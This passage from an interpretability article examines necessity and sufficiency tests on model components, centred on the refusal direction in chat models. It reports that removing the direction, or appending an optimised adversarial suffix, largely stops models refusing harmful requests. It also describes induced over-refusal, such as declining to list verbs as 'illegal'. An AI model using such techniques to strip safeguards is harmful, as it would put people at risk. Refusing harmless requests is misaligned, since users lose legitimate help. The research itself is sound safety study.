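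The gap between the two directions has an exact formula. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect of knocking a unit out, measured as the drop in output, equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction term:

interaction = clean output − output after restoring − output after knocking out + corrupted output.

This term is −1, +1 and 0 in the three toy circuits. It is zero whenever the unit's contribution and the contribution of everything that bypasses it combine additively, and it can grow as the two prompts become more different.

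In real models, the disagreement ranges from negligible to severe. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads, the parts of an attention module that each move information between token positions, by their effects in each patching direction. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by a single word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. In indirect object identification, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave the milk to someone, and should name Mary. On this task, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Many of the later examples use this task because researchers have mapped its circuit in GPT-2 small in unusual detail.

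Passing both the necessity and sufficiency tests is still weak evidence that a unit controls the behaviour if the unit sits late in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Knocking out either the head or the neuron abolishes the answer, but restoring the neuron alone brings it back, because the neuron's clean activity already reflects the head's output. In the extreme case, the researcher restores the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this always has an effect of exactly 1, since the output depends on nothing else. Like the cricket's ultrasound neuron, a late unit can pass because the signal has to go through it.

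### What the two prompts share

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Suppose that in the both-unit circuit B is 1 on both prompts, for example because it tracks something they share. Restoring A then gives min(1, 1) = 1 and knocking it out gives min(0, 1) = 0, so A has a full effect in both directions and looks necessary and sufficient. With a different corrupted prompt on which B is also 0, restoring A gives min(1, 0) = 0 and so has no effect.

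The results also depend on the choice of prompts in a circuit where either unit alone can produce the behaviour. If B is inactive on both the clean and corrupted prompts, A passes the necessity and sufficiency tests. If the clean prompt also activates B, knocking out A has no effect, so A fails the necessity test.

*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, includes this limit in its definition, under which a successful patch shows that the activity was sufficient "in the target context". For the bomb and birdhouse prompts, that context includes the chat format, the language and the request for instructions. A refusal unit might depend on any of these, but patching between the two prompts would not reveal this because both prompts share them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of asking which country Angela Merkel leads and which Joe Biden leads.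 Patching between these questions finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country.

Their remedy is to use several kinds of corrupted prompt. In the Mary and John task, replacing the names shows where the model represents who the people are, while swapping the names' positions shows where it represents their order. A narrow change helps identify what each component does. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide set of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

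### A backup unit

Now suppose a backup unit, C, replaces B. C switches on when the prompt calls for the behaviour but A is off. The output is A + 0.7C. On the clean prompt A is at 1 and C is at 0, so A supplies the whole output of 1. Knocking out A switches C on and leaves an output of 0.7. The measured drop is only 0.3, although A contributed 1.

The figure of 0.7 comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that required recalling a fact, replaced the output of one layer at a time with activity from other prompts, and measured how much each later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer. When they did this to an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of its lost contribution.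 Researchers had suspected that such self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, but this model was trained without it.

Two kinds of change contributed to the 70%. A later attention layer did more to promote the answer, as a backup would. Late MLP layers, which normally hold the leading answer down, also held it down less. To see why the difference matters, compare the backup with a counterweight that always subtracts 0.7 of whatever A contributes:

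| Intervention | Output with a backup | Output with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 |
| Remove A | 0.7 | 0 |
| Remove C | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A and C | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the output by 0.3 in both circuits. If C is a counterweight, that is the entire output, so A is necessary and passes the removal test. If C is a backup, most of the output remains and A fails the test, even though A produces all of the output in the intact model. The size of the drop doesn't distinguish the two circuits, but removing C alone does, because the output rises if C is a counterweight and stays the same if C is a dormant backup.

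Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they removed individual attention heads, in several models and across the full range of the models' training text. They traced part of it to the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream, which makes the remaining contributions larger when one is removed. They traced another part to small numbers of MLP neurons that counteracted a head's output less once the head was removed. They measured only what each head adds directly to the output, so their results may not extend to effects that pass through other components.

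The clearest evidence of true backups comes from the Mary and John task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that contribute most to writing the correct name. The model's margin in favour of that name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, or 11%. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

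Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single units in the intact model may not distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant unit, just as removing C from the intact toy circuit changes nothing. They measure the effect of removing each head, first with the three main heads in place and then without them, and look for effects that grow. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer picked out these backups.

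Whether such units "switch on" is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair reflects a fixed relationship already present in the intact model. Partial removal can test this. Suppose a researcher lowers A from 1 to 0.5 in the backup circuit. If C switches on only when A is silent, the output is 0.5. If C rises in proportion to what A has lost, the output is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. Complete removal cannot distinguish these two cases, because the output is 0.7 in both.

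Ahmad and colleagues ran the graded experiment on four chat models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied these neurons' signal in steps and measured how 81 units in later layers responded. The contributions of 68 units changed measurably and roughly linearly with the signal. As the signal weakened, 52 of these 68 supported the verdict more or opposed it less. This is good evidence against emergency switches in that task, though the team accepts that they may exist elsewhere. It also fits the results of Gong and colleagues, because a proportional backup produces the same extra damage when both units are removed.

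The two kinds of response can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, a small open model, one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal, while the heads that suppress the model's leading answer gradually stopped suppressing it. Opposing heads also explain an odd result from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Knocking out all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the margin for the right name by 3.68, less than knocking out only the 26 heads of the known circuit. Without the circuit, the other heads must on balance favour the wrong name.

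### The value that replaces the activity

Removal tests can give contradictory results depending on which of the common replacement values is used. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes using the unit's activity on another input instead of zero or the mean. One argument for this is that zeros and means can push a model into states that no real input would produce.

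In the earlier invented example, unit U's activity averages 12 on harmful prompts that the model refuses and 2 on harmless prompts that it answers. Suppose the model refuses when U exceeds 5 and answers otherwise. Setting U to zero prevents every refusal. Setting it to 7, its mean over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, prevents none. Resampling, which copies U's value from a prompt drawn at random from the same set, gives roughly 12 or 2 with equal probability and so prevents about half of the refusals. Whether U looks necessary, irrelevant or partly responsible therefore depends on the replacement value.

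Ahmad and colleagues put all these choices on one scale. Let *a* be the unit's activity on the prompt under test and *a′* its activity on the matched prompt of the opposite kind, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. A replacement value *v* then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

Dose is scaled so that the unit's own value is +1, its value on the matched prompt is −1, and the midpoint between them is 0. U is 12 on the harmful prompt and 2 on the matched harmless one, so setting it to zero on the harmful prompt gives a dose of 2(7 − 0)/(2 − 12) = −1.4. This goes past U's level on harmless prompts, so it slightly counter-drives the unit.

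The best dose depends on the task. In a true-or-false judgement, each end of the scale represents an answer, so the midpoint is neutral. A refusal unit's ordinary "off" level is its level on harmless prompts, so −1 is the natural choice. With zero or mean replacement, the researcher can't directly control the dose, which varies from prompt to prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues computed the doses produced by mean ablation, some had absolute values as large as 5.1, because the denominator is tiny when a pair of prompts has nearly equal activities. Resampling varies so much that McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts for each removal.

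### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching a direction is riskier than patching a neuron, because a direction can combine parts with different roles. To patch along a direction *r* of length one, a researcher changes the activity *h* to h + (r·h′ − r·h)r, where *h′* is the activity on the other prompt. The part of *h* at right angles to *r* stays the same.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units to show how activation patching can go wrong. For an input *x*, the hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The network copies its input to its output through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and h₂ is strongly connected to the output but is always 0.

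Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the full effect without changing h₃, the unit that carries the signal. It takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changes the output through h₂.

This direction would pass all three of the 1978 tests. Its activity rises with the input, restoring it produces the full output, and removing it reduces the output to zero. With an input of 5, for example, subtracting the projection leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), which gives an output of zero. The direction's own activity stays within its natural range throughout. Only a separate check of h₂ reveals the problem, because h₂ has moved to values that it never takes on any input.

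Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way, to find where the model represents the order of Mary and John. They scored each patch by the share of the logit difference between the two names that it removed. Patching all the neurons of one MLP layer scored −8%, which means that the patch slightly strengthened the right answer and the layer's own activity had slightly weakened it. Patching a single learned direction in the same layer scored 46.7%. The part of that direction connected to the layer's output scored only 13.5% alone, and the disconnected part scored 0%. A direction they learned in the residual stream scored 140.7%, and its connected part still scored 127.5%. They concluded that this direction was a genuine representation.

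Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that h₃, the unit that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine, would also fail the test, which compares a direction with its connected part. They calculated that patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part of h₃ gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they left the connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), shorter than length one, and rescaling it to length one gives the full 5. Only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output, so the rescaled connected part of the misleading direction also gives 5, and the toy network cannot be used to check whether the test works.

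Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2, because patches along the directions learned in MLP layers changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They considered this a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as a measure because several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the difference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The low rate rules out the claim that one of these directions controls the answer by itself, but it doesn't explain why a direction should have a far larger effect than the layer that contains it.

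Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55%. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such parts. In one small model that judged film reviews, a direction trained this way moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from maximising the effect to matching that of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

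They recommend comparing the effect of patching any learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. By that standard, even the score for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, since patching the whole stream scored only 123.6%. A direction computed as the difference between average activity on two sets of prompts is not trained to produce an effect, so it avoids this source of inflation.

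### Necessity and sufficiency as rates

The normalised effect measures how far a patch moves the output on one pair of prompts, while Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency measure how often an intervention changes the outcome. Knocking out a unit on prompts that produce the behaviour estimates the probability of necessity, and restoring it on prompts that don't produce the behaviour estimates the probability of sufficiency.

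The two kinds of measure can give different results. In the backup circuit, knocking out A always lowers the output from 1 to 0.7. For this same drop, the probability of necessity is zero if the model refuses whenever the output exceeds 0.5, but 100% if the threshold is 0.8.

Reporting the two probabilities separately also doesn't show how often a unit passes both tests. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 prompt pairs in which A is active on every clean prompt and inactive on every corrupted one. In 50 pairs, the behaviour depends only on A, so knocking A out stops it and restoring A produces it. In 30 pairs, either A or B is enough, so restoring A produces the behaviour but knocking it out doesn't stop it. In the other 20, the behaviour needs both units, so knocking A out stops it but restoring A alone doesn't produce it. The probability of necessity is 70% and the probability of sufficiency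 is 80%, but A passes both tests in only 50 pairs. With the same two probabilities, the overlap could be as high as 70 pairs. A researcher who wants to claim both properties should therefore run both patches on the same pairs and report the overlap.

### Sufficiency while the input varies

Restoring a unit tests sufficiency against one corrupted prompt at a time. *WASD* sets a stricter condition, because its pinned neurons must preserve the model's original output while the input changes. The method deletes or replaces tokens in the prompt and calculates precision, the share of edited prompts on which the output stays the same. It adds neurons until precision reaches 90%, then discards any that aren't needed to reach that level.

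This would detect the unit that passed only because B was active on both prompts. If B stays active on 70% of the edited prompts, holding A at 1 preserves the output 70% of the time in the both-unit circuit, which is below the threshold, and every time in the either-unit circuit.

On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the method reached a precision of about 92% on two tasks, using an average of 1.5 neurons for judging sentiment and 2.8 for completing facts. Fixing the three to ten neurons with the largest estimated contributions gave a precision of between 31% and 50%. When the researchers fixed neurons identified from a few Chinese prompts, the model completed 89% of English prompts in Chinese, compared with 60% when the prompt asked for Chinese. These "neurons" come from a substitute model whose components were trained to be easier to interpret, so they are closer to learned features than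 to neurons in the original MLP layers.

These results still do not meet the 1978 standard. The method fixed each neuron at 6.5 times its highest recorded activity on the edited prompts, which gave good results but is far outside the natural range. The researchers also did not remove the neurons to see whether the output persisted, so the experiments provide no evidence that the neurons are necessary.

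## The refusal direction in thirteen chat models

The best-known claim that one feature passes both tests comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). They studied 13 open chat models and found in each a direction that they called "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers have since repeated both tests on newer models, found other directions that pass them, and trained models that still refuse after the direction is removed.

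The 13 models belong to five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. They have between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a computer virus, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for a Memorial Day speech. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the few fixed tokens that a chat template places between the instruction and the reply. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the mean for the harmless instructions (ν) from the mean for the harmful instructions (μ) to get a vector, r = μ − ν. This vector points from the average harmless state to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them.

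Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which gives 160 candidates. The team tested the candidates on 32 new harmful and 32 new harmless instructions. They computed a refusal score instead of generating full replies. The score is log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the reply's first token is one that usually opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". A score above zero means the model is more likely than not to begin a refusal.

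A candidate qualified only if adding it raised the average score on harmless instructions above zero and removing it left the next-token probabilities on those instructions almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output might only block the word "I". Of the qualifying candidates, the team kept the one whose removal lowered the score on harmful instructions the most.

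### The two interventions

Removal subtracts the projection of the residual stream *x* onto the direction:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx),

where r̂ is *r* scaled to length one. The team did this at every layer and token position. Addition shifts the stream by the whole difference between the means:

x′ = x + r.

The team did this at only one layer, the one that *r* came from, but again at every token position.

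Suppose the stream had two coordinates, with an average of (7, 1) on harmful instructions and (4, −3) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a projection of 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 onto r̂. Removal subtracts 5r̂, or (3, 4), and leaves the harmless average, (4, −3). Addition takes (4, −3) back to (7, 1). Removal and addition are exact opposites here only because the harmless average has a projection of zero. If its projection were 3, removal would still reduce the harmful average's projection to zero, which is 3 below the harmless level.

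### Refusals lost and refusals gained

The team ran the removal test on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and the stimulation test on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They had used none of these prompts to find or choose the direction. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the reply was safe.

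The intact models refused nearly all the harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced refusals. The paper charts the rates for all 13 models and prints exact figures for Llama-3 8B, including those for a variant in which the team subtracted *r* at one layer instead of removing the projection everywhere. The last column measures how badly the model predicts its own earlier replies to harmless instructions, so a higher number means more disturbance.

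| Intervention on Llama-3 8B | Replies with a refusal phrase | Replies judged safe | Prediction error on its own harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Removal at every layer | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Subtraction of *r* at one layer | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |

Removing the direction eliminated at least 94 in 95 of the intact model's refusals, or about 99%. The rate could be as low as 85% when measured by the safety of the replies, because some replies neither refuse nor contain anything harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B without the direction politely explained that it is round.

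Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, but probably not all equally strongly. On the harmless instructions used for selection, the average refusal score after addition was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, equivalent to a probability above 99.9% that the reply would open as a refusal. In Llama-3 70B it was 0.13, equivalent to about 53%, so the chosen direction only just qualified. Removing the same direction from the 70B model lowered its score on harmful instructions to −7.8, so the evidence for necessity in that model is much stronger than the evidence for sufficiency.

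The removal result also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues ran 159 further harmful requests and counted the replies that a classifier judged harmful. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of the requests. With its default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it gave harmful replies to 22.6%. For Llama-2 70B, the rates were 62.9% without the system prompt and 4.4% with it.

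The effect of that prompt depends on the model as well as the wording. When the team gave it to Qwen 7B, the rate of harmful replies was 75.5%, only slightly below the 79.2% with Qwen's own prompt. Across 12 system prompts, the rate averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. In Llama-2, then, the direction is close to necessary when there is no system prompt, but with one the model mostly avoids harmful replies even without the direction. Lindsay's warning about context applies here, because a finding that the direction is necessary holds for a particular model with a particular kind of prompt.

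### Harm and refusal in the recordings

The direction is active when the models ordinarily refuse. In Qwen 1.8B, the residual stream aligns strongly with it on harmful instructions and only weakly on harmless ones. But harm and refusal always go together in these recordings. The team also filtered its validation and test sets so that the unmodified model was likely to refuse every harmful instruction and answer every harmless one. A direction that tracked only whether a request was harmful would therefore look the same here as one that tracked the decision to refuse.

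Arditi and colleagues got a model to comply with harmful instructions by appending a string of apparent nonsense that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusal. Across 128 harmful instructions, the string lowered the direction's activity to about the level for harmless instructions, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. This is consistent with the direction representing refusal, but it could still represent harm. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the nonsense, so the model may no longer have detected the harm. The experiment also covered only one model and one string.

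A comparison with base models, which have not yet been trained as chat models, suggests that the direction represents harm. Base models do not refuse, yet in all four that the team examined, the direction was about as active on harmful instructions as in the matching chat models. The team concluded that safety training uses a representation that already exists. So the direction's activity leads to refusal only in a network that has learned to respond to it, and the direction may have represented something else before that training. Arditi and colleagues accept that it may stand for "harm" or "danger".

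The reasons the model invented in the induced refusals suggest the same. When the team added the direction in Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model replied that such information could be dangerous because yoga poses can strain the body. It declined to list present continuous verbs because doing so would be "illegal and unethical". These replies are coherent, complete refusals that refer to the request. But a unit that only triggered refusal would not need to make the model say that listing verbs is illegal. Adding the direction may instead change how the model assesses the request, which then leads it to refuse, much as an experimenter could make a crayfish escape by stimulating the sensory hairs on its tail.

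### Where removal and addition act

The two tests act on different sets of layers. Removal erases the direction from every layer, while addition begins at the layer that *r* came from, which was about a quarter of the way up in Llama-2 70B and more than three-quarters of the way up in Qwen 72B. Since each layer adds to the stream, the added vector also reaches the layers above, and the two interventions overlap there. But the addition test cannot reproduce any effect of removal that arises in the layers below. Anderson and Sternberg's warning about populations therefore applies, because the parts of the network responsible for one result may not be those responsible for the other. Removing the direction everywhere keeps later layers from adding it back, but removing it only from the chosen layer upwards would match the addition test more closely.

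Removing the direction at a single layer can give very different results. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) computed a refusal direction at the last layer of eight chat models and removed it only there. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B collapsed into repetition on half of the prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine between the stream and the direction, which measures how closely they align, averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones. Zero is almost exactly halfway between these averages, so setting the projection to zero removed only about half of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. This is a dose of about −0.07 on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues, where −1 is the harmless level.

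These last-layer results do not contradict the 2024 results, but zero was clearly not a neutral value here. The subtraction variant in the table above has the opposite weakness. It moves harmful prompts to roughly the harmless level but pushes harmless prompts just as far beyond it. This counter-driving fits the much larger prediction error on harmless replies.

Since ν + *r* = μ, adding *r* moves the average harmless state exactly to the average harmful state, so the added vector has a natural size, unlike the extreme values in *WASD*. However, the match is exact only at the one token position where the team measured *r*. They added the same vector at every position, including those in the user's request and the reply, where an ordinary harmful prompt may produce a much smaller difference. The experiment therefore meets the 1978 requirement for the stimulus's strength but not its pattern.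 Adding *r* only at the positions between the instruction and the reply would be a fairer test.

### Other abilities

Arditi and colleagues tested the models' abilities on standard benchmarks, with and without the direction. Most scores barely changed. Llama-3 70B, for example, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. Scores stayed stable partly because the selection rule had already rejected candidate directions whose removal disturbed the models' responses to harmless prompts.

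TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, was different because all 13 models did worse on it without the direction, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and 3.2 on average. The team points out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the intact Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. Without the direction, it called this "the eternal question" and suggested why governments might hide the truth. Correcting a false premise is not refusal in the ordinary sense, so the direction seems to contribute to a broader resistance to the user's request.

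Multiple-choice scores can also miss large changes in what a model writes. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, no intervention changed the MMLU score by more than 0.7 points, yet removing the direction at the last layer substantially changed 88% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to harmless prompts. When another model compared the answers in pairs, it mostly did not rate the new ones as worse.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal (2026)* provides a more closely matched check. It repeats both tests and finds that removing the refusal direction lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal. The paper then tests removal on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. When the model had to answer freely, removal made it less likely to refuse the questions it had mostly refused before. When it only had to choose a letter, the probability of the right letter stayed essentially the same,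 so removal reduced refusal without changing the model's knowledge of these subjects.

### Controls with random directions

Several later papers intervened on random directions in the same way as on the refusal direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models (2026)* finds no systematic change in how often Qwen3-4B declines to answer when random vectors of matched size replace the abstention direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models (2026)* reports the same for three random directions in a small Qwen3 model.

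Removal has also passed this check, with an exception. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP (2026)* reports that removing up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. But in the 1.7-billion-parameter version, removing random directions raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 22% to 45%. Removing the refusal direction raised it to 80%, so a good part of the effect here might come from disturbing the model in general.

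An unchanged refusal rate after a random intervention would mean little if the intervention hadn't changed the replies in any way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checks for this in its study of a different behaviour, replies that "derail". Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the number of derailed replies only fell from 21 to 19 in the first half and stayed at 23 in the second. Removing the fitted direction cut the number to 9 and 5, respectively.

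Removing random directions can disturb other measures more than it disturbs refusal rates. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How? (2026)* tests whether models can tell that someone else wrote the opening of their reply. Removing random directions weakened this ability in all five models that had shown it, and in Qwen3-14B a random direction had about as much effect as the refusal direction. A random control on refusal rates therefore does not support claims about a model's other behaviour.

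Random directions are also a weak comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the refusal direction, and probably to most other things the model represents. A stronger comparison uses vectors that have some other meaning. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors (2026)* adds vectors for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in six models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made harmful requests more likely to succeed, and vectors that pointed along it made them less likely to. This is good evidence that the refusal direction matters, since the effect varied with the vectors' overlap with it. It also means that a vector derived from prompts about something else can change refusal.

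### One direction among many candidates

The selection procedure limits what the 2024 result can establish. The team searched through many candidates for one that would pass both tests. Using new prompts in the final tests guards against a direction that worked only on the selection prompts, but it does not show that the next-best candidates would have failed. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe the paper as "more of an existence proof".

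Later uses of the procedure confirm that other directions often qualify besides the one selected. *From Latents to Wires (2026)* applies the same thresholds to two newer models and finds five qualifying candidates in a Qwen model and three in a GLM model. Candidates from neighbouring layers may be near-copies of one another, so there may be fewer separate mechanisms than qualifying candidates. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models (2025)* shows that directions found by optimisation, rather than by subtracting means, can also induce and remove refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models (2026)* computes a separate direction for each category of refusal and uses the two interventions to test whether a direction is relevant, not to establish that it mediates refusal.

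An identified cell is also easier to find again than a refusal direction. Every goldfish has a pair of Mauthner cells in the same place, but researchers have to search for the refusal direction in each model. Even within the Yi family, Arditi and colleagues took the direction from the fifth-last token of the template in the smaller model and from the last token in the larger one.

### Is a direction the counterpart of a cell?

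A cell has a boundary, a threshold and an output of its own. A direction has none of these. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direction's activity at any layer is also a sum:

r̂ᵀh = r̂ᵀ(starting vector) + the total of r̂ᵀ(output) over all earlier attention heads and MLP blocks.

Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads in Qwen 1.8B that contribute most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. Each MLP neuron also contributes its activation multiplied by the projection of its output column onto that direction. Any component in a later layer can respond to the total.

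The direction is therefore closer to a pooled signal than to a neuron. Removing it cancels one part of each contributing neuron's output and leaves the rest in place. No physiological lesion is so selective, since destroying a cell abolishes all its effects. The nearest anatomical comparison may be the nerve roots that Wiersma cut in the crayfish. Signals from many cells have to pass through these roots, so cutting them abolished the tail flip. Stimulating the motor fibres inside them would make the tail muscles contract, but the roots do not determine when the animal escapes.

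In the terms used in 1978, when a direction passes both tests, the result is evidence about the combined output of a group. The group might be a command system, but the tests don't identify its members or show what any member does alone. They also don't show whether the members compute the decision to refuse or only pass on an earlier judgement that the request is harmful.

### Reasoning models

The 2024 models began their reply immediately, so whether they would refuse had to be settled by the end of the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, and refusal may be settled anywhere in it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested removing the refusal direction from four such models. Three had been trained to imitate the output of larger models, and the fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had been explicitly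 trained to reason about safety rules.

The team improved on the earlier method by comparing requests that each model consistently refused with requests that it consistently answered, all of them harmful or borderline. This makes the resulting direction less likely to track harm alone. They computed one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought, then removed each in turn at every layer and token. The table gives the refusal rate on 487 test prompts. A prompt counted as refused if the model's average compliance score, from 0 to 1, was below 0.4.

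| Model | Intact | End-of-prompt direction removed | Chain-of-thought direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The rates may be slightly inflated, because the team chose the layer for each direction partly by how well it worked on a small subset of the test prompts. Results were weaker on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. With the better direction for each model, the average compliance score rose to 0.89 and 0.82 in the two DeepSeek models but only to 0.60 in Qwen3-8B and 0.56 in GPT-OSS-20B.

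In GPT-OSS-20B, that score reflects damage to the model more than remaining refusals. Removing the end-of-prompt direction left 40% of its outputs unfinished, some of them looping or gibberish, and the team scored these as zero. Almost all the finished outputs complied. Removing the chain-of-thought direction left only 4% unfinished, but across the four models it usually lowered scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5 to 30% of their original value. Necessity therefore holds fairly well in these models, but specificity does not.

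The two directions in each model mostly had low similarity to each other, yet removing either one eliminated most refusals. This matches the circuit in which the behaviour needs both units. The written reasoning may link the two directions. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed the first sentence of the chain of thought on a request about identity theft. The model complied when that sentence described it as trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and refused when the sentence described someone asking it how to do so, each time across 15 replies. The experiments included no stimulation test, so they do not show whether either direction is sufficient.

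### Models trained to keep refusing

Refusal may be concentrated in one direction because of how developers train it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and linked the direction to the repetitive openings of the refusals in its training data. If nearly every refusal begins with the same few words, training changes the model's internal activity in nearly the same way each time. More varied openings spread the changes over more directions and could make refusal harder to remove.

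Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, set out to create redundancy. They first confirmed that removing one direction causes refusal to collapse in four ordinary chat models. They then found a refusal direction by optimisation, removed it, and trained the model to refuse without it. In each further round, they found a new direction, removed it together with all the earlier ones, and trained again. After ten rounds, removing all ten directions at once from Llama-3 8B raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, where each round of training had removed only the newest direction, removing all ten raised the share to 97%.

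Without stimulation, the trained model answered about 98% of harmless requests. Adding any one of three directions cut this to below 10%, and adding either of two others cut it to below 80%. Several directions can therefore induce refusal on their own, although none of them is necessary for it. The leech's swimming neurons posed the same problem for the 1978 definition.

The comparison with the leech is limited because the ten directions are not necessary even as a group. In the last round of training, the model learned to refuse with all ten removed, so it must have been using something else. Five of the ten were almost inactive on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds pushed refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which no search for a single direction would find.

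## Whether refusal is one behaviour with one direction

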